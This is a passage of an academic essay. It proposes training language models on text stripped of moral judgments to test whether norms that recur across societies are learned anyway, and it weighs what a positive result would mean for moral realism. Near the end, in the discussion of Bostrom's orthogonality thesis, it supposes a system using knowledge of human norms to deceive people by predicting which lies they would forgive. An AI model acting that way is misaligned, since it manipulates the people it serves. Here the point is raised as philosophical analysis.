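The formula becomes unreliable when the full model is close to chance. With 400 test pairs for the drill, the 95% margin of error on that 55% would be about ±12 percentage points. If the full model had scored only 60%, the same retention would have a margin of about ±55 points, which would make it useless. This is a serious risk with small models. *Mini Minds* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2023) tested a model trained on 10 million words. Given a few examples, it scored between 49.6% and 53.3% on four of the five parts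 of the ETHICS benchmark. When a full model scores 53.3%, one extra point for the filtered model raises retention by 30 points.

The norm "revenge is acceptable" causes a related problem. If the full model rates revenge as unacceptable, it will score below chance on this norm, and retention will be meaningless. In such cases, researchers should report the change in the score itself. They should also set a minimum score for the full model, say 75%, and not calculate retention below it.

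With a retention figure for each norm, they could then fit a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes:

retention = a + b × recurrence + c × log₁₀(remaining mentions)

Remaining mentions are passages about the conduct that are still in the filtered text. The equation uses their logarithm because going from 10 mentions to 100 probably helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Suppose b is 0.3 and c is 0.05. If two norms have the same number of mentions, one found in 90% of societies would then have retention 21 percentage points higher than one found in 20% (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). Ten times as many mentions would add 5 points. The prediction is that b is above zero.

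Counts of mentions include both leaked judgments and plain descriptions. The analysis should hold leaked judgments constant, but descriptions of lending and quarrelling are what the model is supposed to learn from. If widespread norms are easier to learn because everyday writing is full of the problems they solve, holding descriptions constant would remove the effect the researchers are looking for. They should therefore fit the regression once with only leaked judgments held constant, to test the prediction itself, and again with descriptions also held constant, to test the stronger claim that widespread norms are easier to learn even from the same amount of text.

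### Why seven norms are too few

The survey of 60 societies provides recurrence figures for only seven norms. A researcher could rank those norms by recurrence and by retention and calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of norms and d is the difference between a norm's two ranks. With seven norms, n(n² − 1) is 336, and the correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the squared differences can add up to no more than 12. Suppose the two orders match except that one norm is three places too high, which pushes three others down one place each. The sum is 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, and the correlation is 1 − 72/336 = 0.79, which is just high enough. If the norm were four places too high, the correlation would be 0.64, which is not significant.

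The survey's ranking is too rough for such a demanding test. Defining fairness more broadly could easily have moved it up four places.

Researchers would need about 47 norms to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.4. They would have to code some forty more norms by hand from the ethnographies, because the automated word counts from 256 societies are too inaccurate for this test. The norms would also have to be reasonably independent. Rules about theft, trespass and borrowed tools draw on much of the same text, so counting them as three separate cases would repeat Galton's problem, with norms in place of societies.

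### Asking without moral words

If a model's training data never uses "wrong" in its moral sense, the model can't sensibly answer "Was it wrong to keep the drill?", even if it can predict how everyone in the story will react, because the question would test vocabulary. Researchers could instead write two versions of the story, one in which Tom returns the borrowed drill on Sunday and one in which he keeps it, and end both with "When the barber heard about it, he shook his head." If the model assigns this ending a higher probability after the version in which Tom keeps the drill, it has learned something about the norm.

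Disapproval from the barber is better evidence of a norm because the barber has nothing at stake. Ruth's anger might only reflect the loss of her drill, and a workmate who refused to lend Tom his van might just be careful.

This test would be unfair to a model trained behind the reaction filter, which removes most head-shaking too. Researchers could instead show that model a few stories about other norms, sorted into groups labelled A and B without explanation, and see which group it puts the drill story in. The examples would supply a little ethics data, so none of them could involve property. A probe could also help, but only if it separated good conduct from bad. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on filtered text could still tell medical words from other words nearly as well as an unfiltered model, but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Similarly, a filtered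 model might recognise that a story is about right and wrong without knowing whether the conduct in it is right or wrong.

Researchers should not train the models further on moral examples to improve their answers, because this would put back the text the filter had removed. Proskurina and colleagues did this with a second small model, which was reasonable for their purposes, and it reached 64.6% to 74.1% on the four parts of ETHICS they tested.

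Irrelevant details can also distort the scores. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short passages on subjects such as a foul smell or a pleasant picnic before moral scenarios. When one option was clearly better, the unpleasant passages made a small Llama model less likely to choose it, by about 30 percentage points on average. That drop is larger than the 18-point gap between the two models in the drill example, so the test would have to place each story in many different contexts and use the same contexts for every model.

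Most existing tests also make the task too easy. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 studies of language models' moral competence and found that almost all used scenarios with the morally relevant facts already picked out. By their count, only one made the model find those facts in a raw stream of information. For example, the scenario "Tom borrowed a drill and never returned it" contains little except the broken obligation. A better test would mention the unreturned drill only once in a two-page story about Tom's summer. The stories should be new, because published test questions may be in the training text.

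Snoswell and colleagues also object that three quarters of the studies compared models' answers with a supposedly correct one, although reasonable people disagree about morality. This objection matters less here because researchers would test whether a model's judgments match a norm that people hold, whether or not the norm is good.

### What it would cost

Each of Tice and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 chip-hours to train on H100s, which are widely used for AI. The test would need nine training runs, for one full-text model, four filtered models and four random controls. Researchers would want to repeat each run about three times because results vary by chance. That comes to about 540,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1.1 million at $2 an hour, not counting the extra models for leakage and side effects.

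Very small models are hundreds of times cheaper to train. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a challenge to train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, including children's books and speech addressed to children. Trhlik and colleagues trained such models in about 30 hours each, compared with more than 500 for BERT, and found that they responded to several methods of reducing bias much as BERT did. Leakage is also easier to manage in a small corpus. With the same assumed percentages, a filter would miss about 20,000 of 100 million words. A large language model could check every sentence several times, and people could read the doubtful ones.

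But a very small model may learn too little for the effects of filtering to show. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard from 6 to 36 months of age. With more data, the models' grammar improved at an acceptable rate, but their grasp of meaning and world knowledge improved less than in models trained on synthetic text. Rathi and Radford had the same difficulty with medicine. Only their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, answered exam questions well enough to show whether filtering had worked, and even those needed to be trained on a corpus of educational web pages.

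A model of that size might be a sensible compromise. Rathi and Radford followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which gives 36 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so each run would need about a sixtieth of the compute of one of Tice and colleagues' runs.

| | Very small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 100 million words | 36 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
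| Missed ethics data (same assumptions) | 20,000 words | 7.2 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
| Chip-hours per run | About 30 | About 340 | About 20,000 |
| Main risk | Scores near chance | Weak on subtle norms | Leakage |

Researchers could begin with one medium model trained on the full text. If it met the 75% minimum on most norms, the filtered runs would be worth paying for. If not, they would know before spending a million dollars that they needed larger models.

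### How to read the results

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* specified what each possible result would mean before any model saw the new test pairs. Doing the same here would be especially valuable, because someone who hoped the prediction was true could read several of these results as support. The results are for models trained on text that passed the loaded-word filter, unless a row names another filter.

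| Result | Leakage | Inference from social description | The prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every norm falls to chance | Too small to matter | The model inferred little or nothing | No support, since there is nothing left to rank |
| Every norm survives equally well, including local ones | Possible, so compare stricter and looser filters | Possible | Counts against it |
| Retention rises with recurrence, but not once leaked judgments are held constant | Probably explains the pattern | Not shown | No support |
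| Retention rises with recurrence with leaked judgments held constant, but not with descriptions held constant too | Unlikely to explain it | Likely, because people write more about the problems behind widespread norms | Supported, but not the stronger claim |
| Retention rises with recurrence with both held constant | Unlikely to explain it | Likely, and widespread norms are easier to infer from the same amount of text | Strongly supported |
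| The pattern disappears behind the reaction filter | Unlikely to explain it | Strong evidence that the model learned from blame, thanks and apology | Supported, and the source is clearer |
| The pattern survives the reaction filter | Suspect, since little else remains | Possible only from bare conduct, such as buying a padlock | Supported only if stricter filters give the same result |
| Approval of revenge rises | Unlikely, since leaked moral advice mostly opposes revenge | Likely, from stories that treat revenge as deserved | Some support, from one norm |
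| Non-moral conventions fall as much as moral norms | Unclear | Unclear, because the model may have lost social knowledge in general | No verdict |

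## Would a positive result support moral realism?

If the experiment succeeded, models trained without ethics data would retain widespread norms better than local ones, even after researchers had allowed for leaked judgments. Some people would see this as evidence that the widespread norms are true. Moral realists believe that it could be wrong for Tom to keep Ruth's drill even if everyone approved. A model that reached this verdict without having read it might seem to have discovered a moral fact.

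### The argument from convergence

The argument has three steps:

1. Inquirers who work separately reach the same moral views.
2. The best explanation is that those views are true and that the inquirers have some way of finding this out.
3. So some moral claims are true.

People also treat agreement as evidence of truth in other subjects. If two surveyors measure a hill and both get 412 metres, the hill is probably about 412 metres high. But their agreement would mean little if one had copied the other's figure, or if both had used altimeters with the same fault. Likewise, moral agreement is evidence that a moral claim is true only if copying and shared bias don't explain the agreement. Even then, it wouldn't be enough to support realism, which also holds that moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, because moral claims might be true because of what people care about.

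The philosopher Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar moral beliefs if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. In support, he argued that the best versions of three rival theories agree about which acts are wrong, and wrote that their defenders are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Kantians ask which principles everyone could rationally will, consequentialists ask which would make things go best, and contractualists ask which nobody could reasonably reject.

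Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, replies that agreement on every verdict would still not be enough, because the three theories would give incompatible explanations of why an act is wrong. Philosophers of science have used cases like this, where rival theories fit all the evidence equally well, to argue against scientific realism.

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, relies on history instead of ideal conditions. He argues that societies have been moving towards liberal values, which he defines as the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Every country has outlawed slavery, which Aristotle defended. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about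 half are. Huemer thinks this can't be random drift, because the changes have continued in one direction for centuries, reached nearly every society and fit together into one ethical outlook.

Huemer also doubts that biology can explain liberal values. If they had always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared much earlier. If they began to help only recently, natural selection has had too little time to spread them. Americans stopped tolerating open racism within a few decades, far too quickly for a change in their genes. Cultural change obviously played a part, but Huemer asks why so many cultures changed in the same direction. He answers that people gradually discovered that liberal values are correct, much as they discovered what causes disease.

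Huemer's argument faces Galton's problem, because the countries that changed did not do so independently. Britain used treaties and its navy to press other states to end the slave trade, and campaigners for women's votes learned from campaigners abroad. Huemer could reply that scientific theories also spread through contact, and that people accepted them because the evidence was good. But to apply this to morality, he would have to show that people abandoned slavery because of the arguments against it and not because of outside pressure or a changing economy.

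Even if Huemer is right, his argument gives little reason to infer that a norm is true because it recurs across societies. He expects moral agreement to emerge slowly, and he doesn't expect early societies to agree about morality any more than they did about the origin of the Earth. He also says the belief that one's own children matter more than other people looks like an evolved bias. Helping kin was among the most widespread norms in the survey of 60 societies, but he would not count a model's success in learning it as evidence of moral truth.

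### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that the cause of a belief gives no reason to think the belief true. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you learned that your belief came from such a pill, you should stop relying on the belief until you found evidence for it, even though Napoleon did lose. Joyce thinks natural selection gave humans a tendency to make moral judgments because this tendency helped their ancestors cooperate, and that natural selection would have done so whether or not any of those judgments were true. He concludes that moral beliefs are unjustified unless we can find independent support for them.

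Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses a similar argument against realism itself. People in very different cultures judge that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they have reason to repay good treatment and to shun or punish someone who deliberately harms them. We would expect natural selection to favour these judgments. Street thinks selection acted on older, unreflective tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help those who have groomed it, and that these tendencies later influenced what people came to believe. She doesn't claim that humans inherit the judgments themselves. If humans had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, our considered moral views would probably be very different.

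The realist then has to explain how this history relates to moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes. One option is to deny any relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. You might arrive, but only by luck. She argues that careful reflection wouldn't solve the problem, because people can test a moral judgment only against other moral judgments, which the same history has influenced.

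The other option is to claim that our ancestors survived better because they could recognise moral truths. Street considers this a poor scientific explanation. An animal that fails to notice a predator may get eaten, but it is hard to see how failing to notice an independent moral truth would harm it. Parents who thought they should care for their children left more descendants simply because they cared for them. Her explanation also covers tendencies that many people now consider mistaken, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist can hardly say that people acquired this tendency because outsiders really matter less.

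*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* questions the evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Biology may have contributed less to moral norms than they suppose, since norms can also spread by imitation, punishment and competition between groups. But this gives the realist only limited help. A rule that spreads because it holds a group together would spread whether or not it was true, so a debunker could make much the same argument about culture.

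Debunking arguments also presuppose an objectivist view of morality, as *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) points out. If moral truth depends on what people value, evolution's influence on their values doesn't show that they have missed the truth. The arguments therefore give no direct reason to think that Tom may keep the drill. They challenge the second step of the argument from convergence by offering an explanation of moral agreement that doesn't require independent moral truths.

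### If survival is good

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain why our moral beliefs match independent moral truths, if they do. He suggests that a third thing connects them. Natural selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that favoured survival. If survival, or something closely related to it, is at least somewhat good, those beliefs would have tended to favour what was in fact good, even though its goodness had no effect on evolution. One could make the same argument about cooperation. If cooperation is good, and norms recur because they support it, recurring norms will tend to be at least roughly right.

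Lenman (2014), in *Deliberation, Schmeliberation*, objects that Enoch's argument assumes what is in dispute. To know that evolution pushed us towards the good, we must already know that survival is good. Enoch finds that hard to deny, but creatures that evolved to survive would find it hard to deny whether or not it was true. Lenman also considers it a remarkable coincidence that natural selection, which moral truths couldn't influence, favoured good things.

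Enoch's defenders can answer that some circularity is unavoidable. Nobody can show that the human senses are reliable without eventually using them, and we don't stop trusting sight for that reason. The comparison is partly fair, but we can often catch an error of sight by touching or measuring the object. It is less clear what would catch a moral error that evolution had built into all our values. Enoch shows how a realist could consistently accept the evolutionary story, but someone who doubts realism has no reason to grant his starting point. An experiment on language models couldn't provide that reason either, because retention scores don't measure whether survival or cooperation is good.

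### Moral facts as facts about cooperation

Sterelny and Fraser (2017), in *Evolution and Moral Realism*, offer a version of realism that needs no such coincidence. They argue that moral facts are facts about which norms support stable cooperation, with the gains shared fairly enough that almost everyone has a reason to continue. These facts don't depend on opinion. A village could believe that borrowers may keep whatever they borrow and be wrong about whether lending can last under that rule. Evolution influenced moral thought partly because people who recognised these facts did better, so an evolutionary explanation of a norm can include the facts that make it true.

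Sterelny and Fraser compare moral thought to ancient astronomy. Sailors navigated by the stars and farmers kept calendars, although both were badly mistaken about what planets and stars were. Their methods worked because they had correctly noticed some patterns in the sky. Beliefs about witches were different, because burning people didn't prevent crop failures. They think moral beliefs are a mixture. Some accurately reflect what makes cooperation work, while others survive because they mark who belongs to a group, because everyone expects everyone else to follow them, or because they serve the powerful. Where custom forbids women and men to talk to each other, for example, people have good reason to conform even though the rule prevents useful cooperation.

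On this account, people learn which norms work partly by noticing who can rely on neighbours for help, whom freeloaders exploit and whose family a feud has ruined. A model trained without ethics data could learn something similar from stories in which lenders stop lending and borrowers apologise. A positive result would therefore fit Sterelny and Fraser's view well. If they are right, retention should also depend on whether a norm helps people cooperate, and widespread norms that mainly protect elites should be retained less than their recurrence suggests. Researchers could check this by having people who don't know the retention scores rate how much each norm helps people cooperate.

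Even a clear finding of that kind would leave open whether norms that support cooperation are true. Curry and colleagues could accept it as support for morality-as-cooperation without answering that question. Street considers theories that identify moral facts with natural ones and argues that they only postpone the problem, because the realist still has to explain how we came to identify moral goodness with the right natural facts. If other creatures called something else good, would they be mistaken, or only using the word differently? Sterelny and Fraser give a plausible account of which facts moral thought partly tracks, but it may not satisfy readers who want to know why those facts should have authority over them.

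### Constructivism and the argument from disagreement

Constructivists accept that some moral claims are true but hold that all moral truth depends on what people value or would value on reflection. On the version Street describes, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after making all their judgments fit together. Tom may be mistaken in thinking he is entitled to keep the drill he borrowed from Ruth, because he also thinks that anyone who borrows his ladder should return it.

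Constructivists can explain convergence simply. Most people need help from others and dislike losing what they have, so careful reflection should lead many of them to similar rules. A constructivist could therefore accept that separate societies reach the same moral views, and that some of those views are true, while still rejecting realism.

Other critics argue from moral disagreement. J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that people's ways of life explain moral differences better than the idea that some societies perceive objective values more clearly. He suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the reverse. Disagreement alone is weak evidence against moral realism, because people also disagree about subjects that have objective answers. They may have different information, reason badly or stand to gain from one answer.

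John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) therefore looked for disagreements that would remain without such causes. One example came from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who studied honour in the American South. In one study, employers received letters from a fictional job applicant who had killed a man in a fight over his honour. Employers in the South and West replied more sympathetically than those in the North, but there was no such difference when the applicant's crime was car theft. Doris and Plakias doubted that ignorance or faulty reasoning could explain the broader regional difference in attitudes to violence, and thought it might persist even under ideal conditions.

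This is suggestive, but an employer can sympathise with an applicant without thinking that the killing was right. Nobody can put northerners and southerners under ideal conditions to see whether they would agree, so Parfit's optimism and Doris and Plakias's pessimism both go beyond the evidence. The experiment on language models wouldn't settle this either. It might show that a model easily learns that people resent insults, but not whether well-informed people would come to agree on how to respond to them.

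### Recurrent norms that many people now reject

Revenge and deference to rank are harder cases for the argument from convergence. Ethnographers have recorded both in many unconnected societies, yet many people now think that private revenge is wrong and that high rank doesn't entitle anyone to obedience. If recurrence is evidence of moral truth, it supports these norms too. If training without ethics data made a model's answers more favourable to revenge as well as to respect for property, anyone who took the property result as evidence of moral truth would have to explain why the revenge result wasn't.

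A realist might say that these norms contain something true, perhaps that wrongdoers should face consequences, and that revenge was how people arranged this before there were courts. But agreement on a principle this vague is little evidence for realism, since the principle allows both fines and blood feuds.

Realists can also count only the norms that survive reflection, as Parfit and Huemer would. This is more reasonable, but it makes recurrence much less important. It also risks circularity, because if we exclude revenge on the grounds that we now think it wrong, we are using our moral views to choose the evidence for them. Huemer partly avoids this problem by distrusting beliefs that favour the believer's own group or that natural selection would obviously have encouraged. But that standard would make much of what the survey found suspect, including loyalty to one's group.

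Sterelny and Fraser can explain these cases more easily, because they expect the best norms to vary with a society's size and way of life. The threat of revenge might protect people in a society without courts but cause needless deaths in a society that has them. They also suggest that moral thought may have tracked cooperation better among fairly equal foragers than in the first states, where elites had more control over what people believed. On their view, a norm of deference could be widespread because powerful people in many places had the same interest in promoting it.

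### What a language model adds

A model trained on human text can't provide evidence independent of the people who wrote it. Even if researchers removed every moral judgment from its training data, the remaining text would come from people who held moral norms and lived with others who enforced them. In the surveyors' case, testing such a model would be like estimating the hill's height from the first surveyor's notes with the final figure crossed out. The estimate might show how informative the notes were, but it wouldn't be a second measurement.

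The test also measures how well a model predicts people's reactions, which is different from holding a moral view. A model that predicts the barber will shake his head at Tom has learned how people react when someone doesn't return a drill. To count as another inquirer who had reached the same moral view, the model would at least have to make its own judgment of Tom's conduct, and its score on the barber's reaction can't show that it does.

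In *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, Waldner (2025) proposes using theories about the nature of morality to generate hypotheses about AI. A realist would look for moral distinctions that stay stable across models and situations, while a relativist would expect them to change with context. The proposal is useful because it makes philosophers say what they expect to find. But if all the models had learned from similar human text, anti-realists would also expect stable distinctions, so finding them would be weak evidence for realism.

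Bayes' rule shows how weak. Suppose someone thinks that realism is as likely to be true as false. They give a positive result a probability of 0.6 if realism is true, perhaps because a model might reason its way to a few moral truths as well as inferring norms from stories. They give it a probability of 0.5 if realism is false, because the stories alone might be enough. After a positive result, their probability for realism should be:

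(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 0.545

A positive result would raise someone's belief in moral realism from 0.50 to 0.545, or from 0.20 to about 0.23. The two likelihoods behind these figures are illustrative, but anyone who argues for a much larger increase has to explain why anti-realists should be surprised that a model can learn people's norms from people's stories.

Repeating the experiment on more models wouldn't help much, because models trained on similar text don't give independent results, just as villages that inherited their norms from the same ancestors don't. Ten independent results, each 1.2 times as likely under realism, would together favour realism by a factor of about 6 (1.2^10) and raise belief in it from 0.50 to 0.86. Results from ten similarly trained models would raise it less.

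A result that copying makes unlikely would be more informative. Researchers could remove every criticism of slavery from the writing of a society that accepted it, train a model on what remains, and then give the model time to reason about whether slavery is wrong. They could do the same with writing from other slave-owning societies that had little contact with the first. If all the models came to condemn slavery for similar reasons, this would be surprising if models only reproduce the beliefs of the people whose writing they were trained on. If the result had a probability of 0.3 under realism and 0.1 under anti-realism, it would raise the probability of realism from 0.50 to 0.75.

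Constructivists would be less surprised, because the text might still contain enslaved people's pleas and accounts of their escapes, along with slave owners' belief that they themselves should not be enslaved. A model could condemn slavery by applying the owners' principles consistently. To distinguish realism from constructivism, researchers would need learners whose needs and attitudes were very different from ours, such as artificial agents that had never encountered human text and gained nothing by cooperating. If such agents still concluded that exploiting one another was wrong, constructivists would find that much harder to explain. However, it is hard to see how anyone could recognise that conclusion in agents without a language, and teaching them a human language would reintroduce human attitudes.

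A negative result would not refute realism either. With the original figures, it has a probability of 0.4 if realism is true and 0.5 if it is false, so belief in realism would fall only from 0.50 to about 0.44. Few realists have claimed that a system could discover moral truths by learning to predict text, and Huemer thinks that some moral knowledge takes societies centuries of reflection. The models in an affordable experiment would also be small. If a small model failed to find a moral truth, that would be no better evidence against the truth than its failure to prove a theorem would be against the theorem.

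### Would a model follow the norms it recognised?

Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation not to do it. Externalists think a person can make that judgment and have no such motivation. If internalism were true of every possible mind, a model that really judged it wrong to keep the drill would have some tendency to return it.

Realists can reject internalism. Nebel (2012) discusses an imagined world in which people accept moral principles without any matching motivation. He argues that Parfit can't dismiss this world as impossible, because Parfit's argument for convergence requires that believing a moral principle is enough for accepting it. Sterelny and Fraser also separate moral facts from motivation, since they think these facts motivate people because of deep features of human personality that evolution and upbringing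 produce. A language model has no evolutionary history or childhood of this kind, so it could represent the same facts without caring about them.

Even if internalism were true, it would offer less reassurance than it seems to. If a model calls an act wrong and does it anyway, an internalist can say that the model never made a genuine moral judgment and only reported what people call wrong. That description doesn't change what the model does. It also weakens the argument from convergence, because a model that makes no moral judgments can't have reached the same moral views as anyone else.

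In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing effective means. A system could use accurate knowledge of human norms to help people, or to deceive them by predicting which lies they would forgive. The thesis concerns what is possible, so it doesn't imply that models trained on human text are likely to have harmful goals.

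Bostrom argued that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there were objective moral facts that motivated everyone who fully understood them, because a system might plan extremely well and still lack whatever that understanding requires. Waldner makes the related practical point that a system could represent ethical categories without being constrained by them.
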